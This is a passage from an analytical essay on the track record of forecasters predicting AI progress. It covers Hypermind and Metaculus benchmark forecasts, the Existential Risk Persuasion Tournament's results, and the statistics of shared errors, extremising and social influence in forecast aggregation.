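That second MMLU miss is difficult to defend. The record of 67.5% belonged to DeepMind's model Chinchilla, but Minerva was much better at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. It scored 75.0% on them, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system with the strengths of both would therefore score:

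67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

The crowd's median forecast for a year ahead was lower than this, at 72.5%. Steinhardt published the calculation and called the forecast too low about a month before Hypermind stopped taking forecasts. By October, a new Google model, Flan-PaLM, had reached 75.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record of 86.4% in 2023.

A contestant commenting on Steinhardt's review suspected that Hypermind's traders were less well informed than other forecasters, and that showing them the current record had lowered their guesses. Some may also have failed to update old forecasts. The same contestant had learned GPT-4's score months before its release and felt obliged not to forecast on the MMLU question, so the crowd lacked at least one person who knew the answer.

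Metaculus did better than Hypermind with fewer forecasters. On Metaculus, 36 people forecast the 2023 MMLU score, while Hypermind ranked 146 contestants in its 2022 round. But Metaculus opened these questions days after Minerva came out, so they don't show whether its forecasters would have predicted the first jump. Its median eventually settled at 86.6%, almost exactly right, but only after OpenAI had published the score, so the July 2022 forecast is the one that tests foresight.

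Steinhardt's forecast came from a one-hour meeting of his research group. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark's release, and at that pace they would reach 85% by June 2023. The group guessed that progress would slow to 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. It also listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed the size of each, and this again gave about 71% if a large laboratory tried. Steinhardt allowed for a 12% chance of no real progress and settled on 71%, then moved to 73% because the Metaculus forecast was higher.

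The reasoning held up fairly well when he checked it a year later, though he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data. The rules also helped him. The biggest item on his list was a better way of choosing among a model's many answers to the same problem. OpenAI researchers found one that added about ten points, but they had trained it on data the question did not allow. If it had counted, the result would have been close to 80%, and his median would have been too low instead of slightly too high.

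The Metaculus forecasts for later years were much closer than Hypermind's 2021 forecasts. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for MATH were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025, about 7 or 8 points below the probable results. Hypermind's medians for the same years were about 60 and 43 points too low. For MMLU, the Metaculus medians were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Those forecasts look sound, since the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that current models score above 90%.

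### Why the first forecasts were so low

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, gave forecasters a reason to be cautious. It found that larger models did only slightly better, and concluded that substantial progress would take new algorithms as well as scale. Google's Minerva results largely supported that conclusion. The largest of Minerva's three versions had nearly nine times as many parameters as the middle one but scored only 7 points more. The middle version solved about 28% of the problems when it answered each one once, and about 43% when it answered each one many times and Google counted the most common answer. Google had also given all three versions extra training on mathematical text and prompted them to write out their reasoning step by step. The paper was right about what progress required, but nobody should have concluded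 from this that progress would be slow.

The crowd probably did not simply copy the authors' pessimism, because it was more optimistic than they were. When Steinhardt saw the forecast of 52% for 2025, he wrote that his own range might not have reached 50%. Lifland also expected slower progress than the crowd did. The combined forecast therefore beat at least two well-informed people, as aggregation is supposed to do, but it could not correct an error that nearly everyone had made.

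Contestants also had very few data points. The only MATH scores available in 2021 seem to have been those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and two poor results from general-purpose language models are weak evidence of what a team that set out to solve the problems could achieve. The crowd expected progress to speed up (its four medians lie close to a straight line on the log-odds scale), but it had almost no data for estimating the rate.

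Better use of reference classes might have helped. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, Lifland (2022) names two mistakes. One was underestimating the easy improvements that researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. The other was giving too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. On LAMBADA, an earlier benchmark, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. On another, SuperGLUE, models had passed human performance in about 18 months. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

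This explanation seems the most useful, since forecasters could have allowed for a large jump without guessing which methods would produce it. It also fits the smaller errors on the two vision benchmarks, which were older. But it is easy to pick out LAMBADA in hindsight, and Lifland knew of no thorough count that also included benchmarks where progress was slow.

Low pay probably mattered less. An average of $20 per forecast pays for little research, but Samotsvety's forecasters were well paid and still expected much slower progress.

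The contest may be weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. When a reader argued that such misses should make people expect human-level AI sooner, Lifland replied that these were only a few data points, and that an earlier analysis of Metaculus had found weak signs of the opposite error. The crowd made that opposite error in this contest too, when it overestimated progress on robust CIFAR-10. MATH and MMLU are also closely related. They share a lead author, both consist of written exam questions, and the same wave of language models raised the scores on both. The four MATH misses in the table all come from one set of forecasts made in 2021, so they hardly count as separate failures.

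Hypermind's second miss on MMLU is separate evidence, because its contestants had a chance to revise their forecasts after seeing the first results. Metaculus forecasters had much the same information that summer, but their median was about 4 points too low, compared with 14 points for Hypermind's.

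## Metaculus's record on resolved AI questions

Metaculus offers a broader test than the Hypermind contest, which covered only four benchmarks. It has asked hundreds of questions about AI, on subjects from benchmark scores to chip prices. Three reviews have compared its forecasts with the outcomes. The first, in July 2021, found weak signs that the crowd expected too much progress. In May 2023, Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked at Metaculus, defended the forecasts as clearly better than guessing. Two months later, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on most other things. Prieto wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making foundation that had commissioned the tournament's questions.

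Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each review measured:

| Review | Resolved questions | Forecast scored | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 41 yes-or-no, 16 numeric, 7 date | Mostly the Community Prediction | A quarter of the way through the question's life |
| Mühlbacher and Scoblic | 64 yes-or-no, 88 numeric or date | Community and Metaculus Predictions | Averaged over the question's life |
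| Prieto | 69 numeric | Metaculus Prediction | When the question closed |

The samples also overlap, so these are not three independent verdicts.

### The 2021 review

The 2021 review started with all 259 AI questions on the site, many of which had attracted few forecasters. A quarter of the way through their lifetimes, questions in a separate AI section had a median of 12 predictions, compared with 39 for AI questions on the main site. Only 64 questions relevant to the pace of progress had resolved.

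Of those, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. The crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, the chance of a count that low was about 2.5%. But when the reviewer replaced the crowd's median on each question with the 25th percentile of its forecasts, the chance rose to 25%, so a fairly small error in the probabilities could explain the result.

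Sometimes progress fell short because nobody had tried. On one question, a team had met the technical requirements but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the criteria also required. A forecaster can be right about what AI can do and still get such a question wrong.

Of the 16 numeric questions, eight resolved with faster progress than forecast and eight with slower, but the crowd was overconfident. Only two results fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where a calibrated crowd would expect eight. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated crowd would have about a 1 in 500 chance of two or fewer. Both of those questions were about how many papers on a topic would appear in a year, which forecasters could probably predict by extending the trend.

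### Benchmarks and everything else

Open Philanthropy's tournament had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and it offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. For each one Prieto worked out the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the result fell, counting a high percentile as faster progress than expected. An unbiased forecaster's results would spread evenly from 0 to 100, and across the whole tournament they were consistent with that. The even spread hid opposite errors in different categories:

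| Category | Questions | Faster than the median forecast | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| Computing power | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Number of publications | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 7 |

(One benchmark result equalled the median to two decimal places and counts here as faster.) The economic results were also consistent with no bias.

The benchmark errors were very different from the MATH miss. On Cityscapes, which tests how well a system labels objects in street scenes, the forecast for June 2021 put half its probability between 83.32% and 83.42%. The result was 84.30%, less than one point above that range, but it fell at the 96th percentile because the distribution was so narrow. Fifteen of the 32 benchmark results landed in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, where eight would be expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Prieto suspected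 that forecasters had moved their predictions towards the current record as months passed without a new one, then missed a routine improvement that came after the question closed.

The crowd could also greatly overestimate progress on a benchmark. The median forecast for the best score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in February 2023 was almost 1.5 million, but the question resolved at 43,791, the bottom of its range.

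Outside benchmarks, some of the largest errors had little to do with AI research. Forecasters expected the best graphics chips to deliver 68.8 units of performance per dollar in January 2022, but the actual figure was 23.2. Prieto blamed a price spike caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters also expected exponential growth in publications to continue, with about 9,600 papers on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, but about 8,100 appeared.

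Prieto suggested that AI may be improving quickly on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lag behind, but doubted that the other measures were very informative about AI. The supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

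Prieto's accuracy score compares the probability a forecast gave to the actual result with the probability given by an even spread over the question's range. Each doubling adds one point. The tournament average was 0.70, equivalent to about 1.6 times the even spread's probability. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times. Tournament questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and within that range, having more made no visible difference.

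In the discussion of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Peter Mühlbacher objected to the comparison because many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved. Such a long gap is unusual on Metaculus and makes the closing forecasts harder to get right. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

Prieto found no clear decline in accuracy at longer forecasting horizons. But the 95% interval around that estimate includes a drop in score of 0.002 points per extra day, which would add up to 0.73 points over a year. That is more than the crowd's average lead over a forecast that spreads probability evenly. The tournament therefore doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy at longer horizons.

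Other data on time horizons can suggest that distant events are easier to forecast. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found a Brier score of 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead on PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists, and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. This is probably because people ask different questions about the distant future. If few of those events happen, forecasters can score well by giving every question a low probability, without any insight into the individual cases.

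### Is 0.207 close to chance?

According to a March 2023 analysis of Metaculus's track record, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence", which is close to random because a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. Mühlbacher and Scoblic replied that this figure came from a subset of the site's AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, the score was 0.207, which they considered far better than chance.

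Always answering 50% is a low bar, though. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tested a simple rule that looks only at how earlier questions in the same categories turned out:

Probability = (1 + number resolved yes) / (2 + number resolved)

If three of ten earlier questions had resolved yes, the rule would give 4/12, or 33%. It needs no knowledge of AI at all. The scores compare as follows, with lower being better:

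| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Grilo's rule, AI questions | 0.248 |
| Community Prediction, AI questions | 0.207 (Grilo: 0.210) |
| Metaculus Prediction, AI questions | 0.182 (Grilo: 0.160) |
| Community Prediction, all subjects | 0.127 |

The crowd beat the rule, but its lead was about a third as large on AI as on all subjects together.

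How good a score of 0.207 seems depends on how one interprets it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets about this score, on average, when every event has a 29% chance and the forecaster predicts 29%, because 0.29 × 0.71 is about 0.21. Mühlbacher and Scoblic reasoned this way. Grilo pointed out that a person would also score 0.210 by giving 54% to everything that happened and 46% to everything that did not, and thought that moving from 50% to 54% would not usually change a decision.

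Mühlbacher and Scoblic supported their case with a simulation. It assumed that the crowd was perfectly calibrated, so that a question with an average forecast of 30% had a 30% chance of resolving yes. They repeatedly drew random outcomes for all 64 questions and scored the same forecasts each time. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207, Metaculus's actual score, so a perfectly calibrated crowd could easily have scored the same.

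This means 0.207 doesn't prove poor calibration. A separate, rough calculation can test whether a crowd that knew nothing could have scored as well. Suppose forecasters say 30% or 70% on each of 64 questions and pick the right side half the time, by chance. They score 0.09 when they lean the right way and 0.49 when they lean the wrong way, an average of 0.29. To reach 0.207, they would need to be right on at least 46 questions, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 1,000. So Metaculus was right that the crowd knew something, at least if the questions were independent.

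Its other defence, that AI questions are probably harder than most, is less convincing. The Metaculus Prediction used the same people's forecasts as the Community Prediction, but weighted them by past performance and extremised the result. It did clearly better on the yes-or-no questions, so the Community Prediction had left some of the crowd's information unused.

The order reversed on questions with a numeric or date answer, where the Community Prediction had an average CRPS of 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103 (lower is better). An even spread scored 0.172. In the comments on the review, Metaculus explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising increased the overconfidence. An adjustment that helps with one type of question can evidently hurt with another, even when the subject and the forecasters are much the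 same.

### How little 64 questions can show

If a forecaster correctly gives each of 64 independent questions a 30% chance, about 19 should resolve yes, but luck could easily produce anything from 12 to 26. The same forecaster's Brier score would be 0.165 with 12, nearly as good as Metaculus's score on all subjects combined, and 0.253 with 26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

Calibration is even harder to judge because it requires grouping the questions by forecast probability, and ten groups would hold only about six questions each. If six events each have a 70% chance, three or fewer will happen about a quarter of the time. A chart would then show a forecaster who correctly said 70% being right half the time or less. Mühlbacher and Scoblic drew such a chart and found that about half of its 50% intervals included perfect calibration. A calibrated crowd would produce that result,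 but with so few questions, a moderately biased crowd could too. Mühlbacher and Scoblic therefore drew no conclusion about whether the crowd was calibrated.

The worse of two forecasters can also score higher when there are few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with random noise in their probabilities beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question contests.

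All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but several AI questions often cover the same thing. The 32 benchmark questions in Prieto's sample cover only 13 tests or indexes, each at up to three dates. The 17 publication questions cover six research fields, and in several of those fields, papers from most of 2021 count towards two questions. The two worst misses on chip prices came from the same price spike. Metaculus scores each subquestion in a group as if it were a separate question, so one surprise can count several times in the record.

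A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n questions have errors with an average correlation of r, their average score is about as reliable as that of this many independent questions:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of just 0.05 between questions, 64 questions provide about as much evidence as 15 independent ones (64/4.15). Nobody has measured the correlation for Metaculus's AI questions, but a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would shift many of their outcomes in the same direction.

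### Questions that can only resolve early one way

A question such as "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can't resolve no until the deadline has passed. Until then, the record of resolved questions of this kind includes only events that happened.

Imagine 100 questions of this kind, all opened on 1 January 2021. Exactly 20 of the events will happen, two in each year. One crowd says 20% on every question and never changes its mind, so it is perfectly calibrated. A second crowd says 40%, which is twice as many as will occur. Their records develop like this:

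| Record at the end of | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Brier, 20% crowd | Brier, 40% crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2026 | 12 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2030 | 20 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

For almost ten years, the calibrated crowd appears to have badly underestimated progress, and the crowd that expected too much progress has the better score. The calibrated crowd scores better only once the remaining 80 questions resolve.

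Counting the open questions as well fixes this problem. If the calibrated crowd spread its 20% evenly over the ten years, it expected six of the 100 events to have happened by the end of 2023, and six had.

The 41 date questions in the 2021 review, taken together, suggest that the crowd slightly overestimated the pace of AI progress. On eleven of them, the crowd had put the chance that the event would have happened by the time of the review at 25% or more. Those probabilities implied at least five or six events, but only four had happened. Looking only at the seven resolved questions would suggest the opposite, because six resolved earlier than the crowd expected. The sample is tiny, however, and one of the unresolved questions arguably should have resolved already.

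Tests of AI forecasting programs have the same flaw. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare it to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can already know the answer only if it is yes. They found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of scoring.

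Prieto's sample does well by that standard. Questions about the best benchmark score on a fixed date resolve on schedule however fast progress is, so early resolution can't explain why the crowd underestimated those scores. It probably can't explain the 2021 result on yes-or-no questions either. Those questions all had horizons of less than a year, and early resolution would have made the crowd look too cautious, but the reviewer found the opposite.

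### The moment of scoring and the missing questions

Scoring forecasts just before questions resolve overstates how well the crowd predicts in advance. In 2023 the Community Prediction on AI questions scored 0.198 at resolution, 0.205 a month earlier, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier. The last figure is slightly worse than a constant 50% forecast would score, but it comes from just 13 questions, because most questions had not been open for a year. On the same 13, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107, better than its 0.128 at resolution. Differences between the questions scored at each point may explain as much of the pattern as time does.

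Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced averaging scores over a question's whole lifetime, partly to deal with questions that resolve early, but an average still mixes old forecasts with new ones. Metaculus now also calculates "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at one set time, normally when the site first reveals the Community Prediction. Spot scores are more useful to someone who has to act on a forecast long before the outcome.

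Some questions are missing from the record because they were never resolved. After the 2021 review appeared, someone who had written many AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 that were overdue, but had not done so eighteen months later. The review covered only 64 resolved questions, so 40 more could have changed its result in either direction.

Metaculus's record also excludes annulled questions. Metaculus once asked when an AI program would forecast better than humans on its site, and the crowd predicted August 2032. Metaculus annulled the question, so that forecast will never receive a score, even though bots nearly matched the site's professional forecasters in its own contest by 2026.

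There seems to be no later review of the crowd's record on AI questions and no published analysis with a current score. Metaculus has turned to studying AI programs as forecasters, and its *AI forecasting in 2026* summarizes eleven analyses on that subject. In 2023, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but expected forecasters to have learned from it. Metaculus opened a question on whether the underestimates would continue, but no result appears to have been published.

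Individual questions are a poor substitute for such a review. On one Metaculus question about the introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, the crowd's median forecast for one year was 11.9% and the result was 7.08%. The median was too high, but the result fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, and the crowd consisted of nine people.

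## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and errors that forecasters share

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, instead chose 169 people for their forecasting records or expertise and had them debate one another for four months. The main questions concerned human extinction and other catastrophes. Participants also answered shorter-term questions, including some about AI's scores on benchmarks, and 38 of these shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025.

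### Four months of argument

About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological risks. One of the institute's posts, written with Rose Hadshar, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another, written with Bridget Williams, reverses the numbers. The second is probably right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, compared with only about 30 AI experts.

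*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophes and a random selection of 45 shorter-term ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

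The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. Few people would wait until 2100 for a bonus, so for distant dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger and others had tested this method on short-term questions with 1,500 members of the public. People who predicted superforecasters' answers did about as well as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The tournament also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful.

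Karger calls the experts a "convenience sample". About 500 people applied, many through professional networks. Some had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. More experts than superforecasters dropped out.

The debate changed few minds. Superforecasters initially put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and AI experts put it at 6%. Their final forecasts were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the right answer would not be known soon enough to embarrass them.

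### The first 38 results

That excuse does not cover the questions that came due within three years. For four AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
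| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. An unbiased group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups expected slower progress on all four.

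On climate technology, both had expected faster progress:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The two groups erred in the same direction on all six questions, so averaging their forecasts would have been less accurate than using the better group's alone. Karger had warned in 2024 against assuming that the truth lay between the superforecasters' forecasts and the experts'.

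Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of forecaster did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

Two simple rules were harder to beat. The "no-change" rule forecasts that a quantity will stay where it is, and the trend rule extends its recent path. On average, individual participants beat neither. The institute notes that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, conditions in which both rules do well.

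The no-change rule is flawed for AI benchmarks because a record score can only stay the same or rise. The trend rule predicts improvement, but it can predict too much, as Steinhardt's straight line for MATH did.

Economists seem to do better against such rules. In Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's data, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its past values missed by 31% on average, while the crowd missed by about 20%.

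The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual participant. If accuracy followed a bell curve, the median would have beaten about five participants in six. There is weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

### Why 169 forecasters can count as two

The median forecast can be more accurate than most participants' forecasts and still be badly wrong about AI, because combining forecasts removes only the errors that participants don't share.

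Suppose the best score on a test turns out to be 70. All 169 forecasters underestimate the pace of progress, which lowers each forecast by 20 points, and each also makes an individual error of about 15 points, up or down. A typical forecaster then misses by 25 points (the square root of 20² + 15²). Averaging divides the individual error by 13 (the square root of 169), shrinking it from 15 points to 1.2, but leaves the shared 20-point error unchanged. The average forecast is therefore close to 50 and misses by about 20 points. That is less than the typical 25, but about half of the individual forecasters come closer.

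The general formula needs two quantities. One is s², the variance of a single forecaster's error, and the other is r, the correlation between two forecasters' errors over many questions. The variance of the sum of n errors is ns² from the individual terms plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives:

Variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays at r. If the errors were independent, the variance would be s²/n. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent forecasters the crowd is worth:

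Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The same formula earlier turned Metaculus's 64 questions into about 15. Applied to people, it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 169 people | Effective number, 10,000 people | Typical error of the average of 169, relative to one person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 45% |
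| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 90% |

If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the tournament's 169 forecasters are equivalent to about two independent ones. Ten forecasters would already be equivalent to 1.8, so the other 159 together add less than 0.2.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out bounds of this kind and called them "remarkably low". The result surprised people, so *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) tries to explain it intuitively.

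The correlation of 0.5 is only illustrative. The real correlation varies by subject, and was probably higher on AI than on most of the tournament's other topics. But it can't have been close to zero overall, because with independent errors the median forecast should have beaten nearly every forecaster, and it beat only five in six.

Economic forecasts show a similar gap between real crowds and ideal ones. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that the combined forecast in a long-running American survey of professional economists had only a moderate advantage over the individual economists. In artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters, the combined forecast almost always beat most of the members.

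Although the formula describes a mean and the tournament reported medians, this makes little difference here, because taking the median doesn't remove an error that everyone makes either.

Forecasters can agree and still be wrong, because the variance among their answers to one question reflects only the individual part of the error, s²(1 − r). In the invented example, an observer would see forecasts scattered about 15 points either side of 50 but could not detect the 20-point error they shared. Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy on average, since Reia and Fontanari found larger crowd errors where the economists disagreed more.

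### When to push the average away from 50%

Whether extremising helps depends on whether the forecasters hold different information.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain this with two coins. One is fair and the other has two heads. Somebody flips one at random and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. Suppose two forecasters both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, the coin has come up heads twice and the combined forecast should be 4/5. The odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1, which doubles the log-odds. The average is 2/3 either way, and the person combining the forecasts can't tell from them which case applies.

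For larger groups, Satopää and colleagues derived a typical amount of extremising, on a scale similar to log-odds:

Factor = N / (1 + (N − 1) × λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′))

N is the number of forecasters and λ is the proportion of one person's information that another also has. Each person has a share δ of all the relevant information, and the whole group has a share δ′. The first part is the effective number again, with overlapping information in place of correlated errors. If everyone knows the same things, λ is 1, δ equals δ′, and the factor is 1, so the average should not move. The less their information overlaps, the further the average should move.

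*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs none. The tournament's participants had read one another's arguments for months, so there was little case for extremising their forecasts, even if those forecasts were unbiased.

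*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that another argument for extremising applies to means but not medians. A person whose honest answer is 2% can err upwards by 20 points but downwards by only two, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The only reason left to extremise a median is the first one, that people give less extreme forecasts because they know they have seen only part of the evidence.

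Satopää and colleagues assume throughout that each forecaster is calibrated. The tournament's forecasters were not calibrated on AI, and extremising would have made their forecasts worse. Take a 10% forecast. The odds are 1 to 9, and doubling the log-odds squares them to 1 to 81, or 1.2%. If the event happens, the Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.98 and the logarithmic score from 2.30 to 4.41 (lower is better for both). Doubling the log-odds of the tournament's forecasts would have had this effect:

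| Result | Superforecasters | After doubling | Domain experts | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 1.0% | 21.4% | 6.9% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.6% | 25% | 10% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 6.0% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.06% | 8.6% | 0.9% |

Moving forecasts from 10% to 1.2% improves the logarithmic score only if fewer than about 4% of the events happen. That may well be true of wars and pandemics, so an adjustment tuned on a whole tournament can look sensible and still make the forecasts on one subject worse. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related worry that whoever combines the forecasts has to choose the extremizing factor and can choose it to fit past questions.

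Organisers can also move an aggregate forecast toward 50%. Halving the log-odds turns 10% into 25% and would have raised the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold to 13%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when this "anti-extremising" is appropriate. It would have been appropriate for AI benchmarks in 2022, but the organisers would have needed to know beforehand that the crowd was too confident about AI in particular.

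### What discussion does to a shared error

The tournament's organisers hoped that debate would bring people closer to the truth. Experiments on social influence suggest that whether it does depends on people's initial views.

According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, individual errors cancel when people's guesses are independent and evenly spread around the right answer. If most people start on the same side of the right answer, seeing other guesses can make the group's estimate worse. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people move towards the more common values, so that a biased group bunches more tightly around its wrong answer. The group then appears to outsiders to have reached a consensus.

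Other results are more favourable. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that people's estimates improved after they saw those of others, by about as much whether they saw all of them or only the average. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to find out why such studies conflict. It concluded that the effect depends on both how far a few people dominate the network and how the first estimates are distributed, and that neither factor alone is enough to predict it.

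The tournament's question about the cost of the most expensive AI training run looks like a case of harmful influence. For 2024, the superforecasters predicted about $35 million and the experts about $65 million. In September 2024, Karger said that both forecasts would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'. For 2030, the experts started far above the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts during the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Some teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting back.

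*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the final forecasts with estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%, so any average of the two groups' forecasts, however weighted, would have fallen below it.

Paying each person for accuracy may add to the problem. A participant who trusts a colleague's judgement improves their expected score by moving towards the colleague's number. The group then counts the colleague's information twice and loses whatever the participant knew. The experiments in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* support the general point that individual rewards can increase conformity.

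An organiser has few ways to detect shared information while the questions are still open. The coin example shows why the forecasts alone are not enough. Once many questions have resolved, the organiser can estimate how strongly each pair of forecasters' errors are correlated and give less weight to near-duplicates. Satopää and colleagues note that this requires a large experiment in which each person makes many forecasts. The tournament had 38 resolved questions on several subjects, too few to estimate the correlation on AI alone.

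Reciprocal scoring offers a hint about how independent the forecasters' judgements were, though the institute designed it for another purpose. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar's post suggests this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, 80 or 90 of them contribute much less independent judgement than their number implies.

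*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who barely change their estimates after seeing what others think, on the theory that people with good information of their own have less reason to follow the group. The tournament recorded forecasts before and after each round, so this method could be applied to it. But stubborn people also barely change their estimates, and Karger found that hardly anyone in the tournament changed their mind much, so it might be hard to tell informed forecasters from stubborn ones this way.

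### Skill or a leaning towards faster progress

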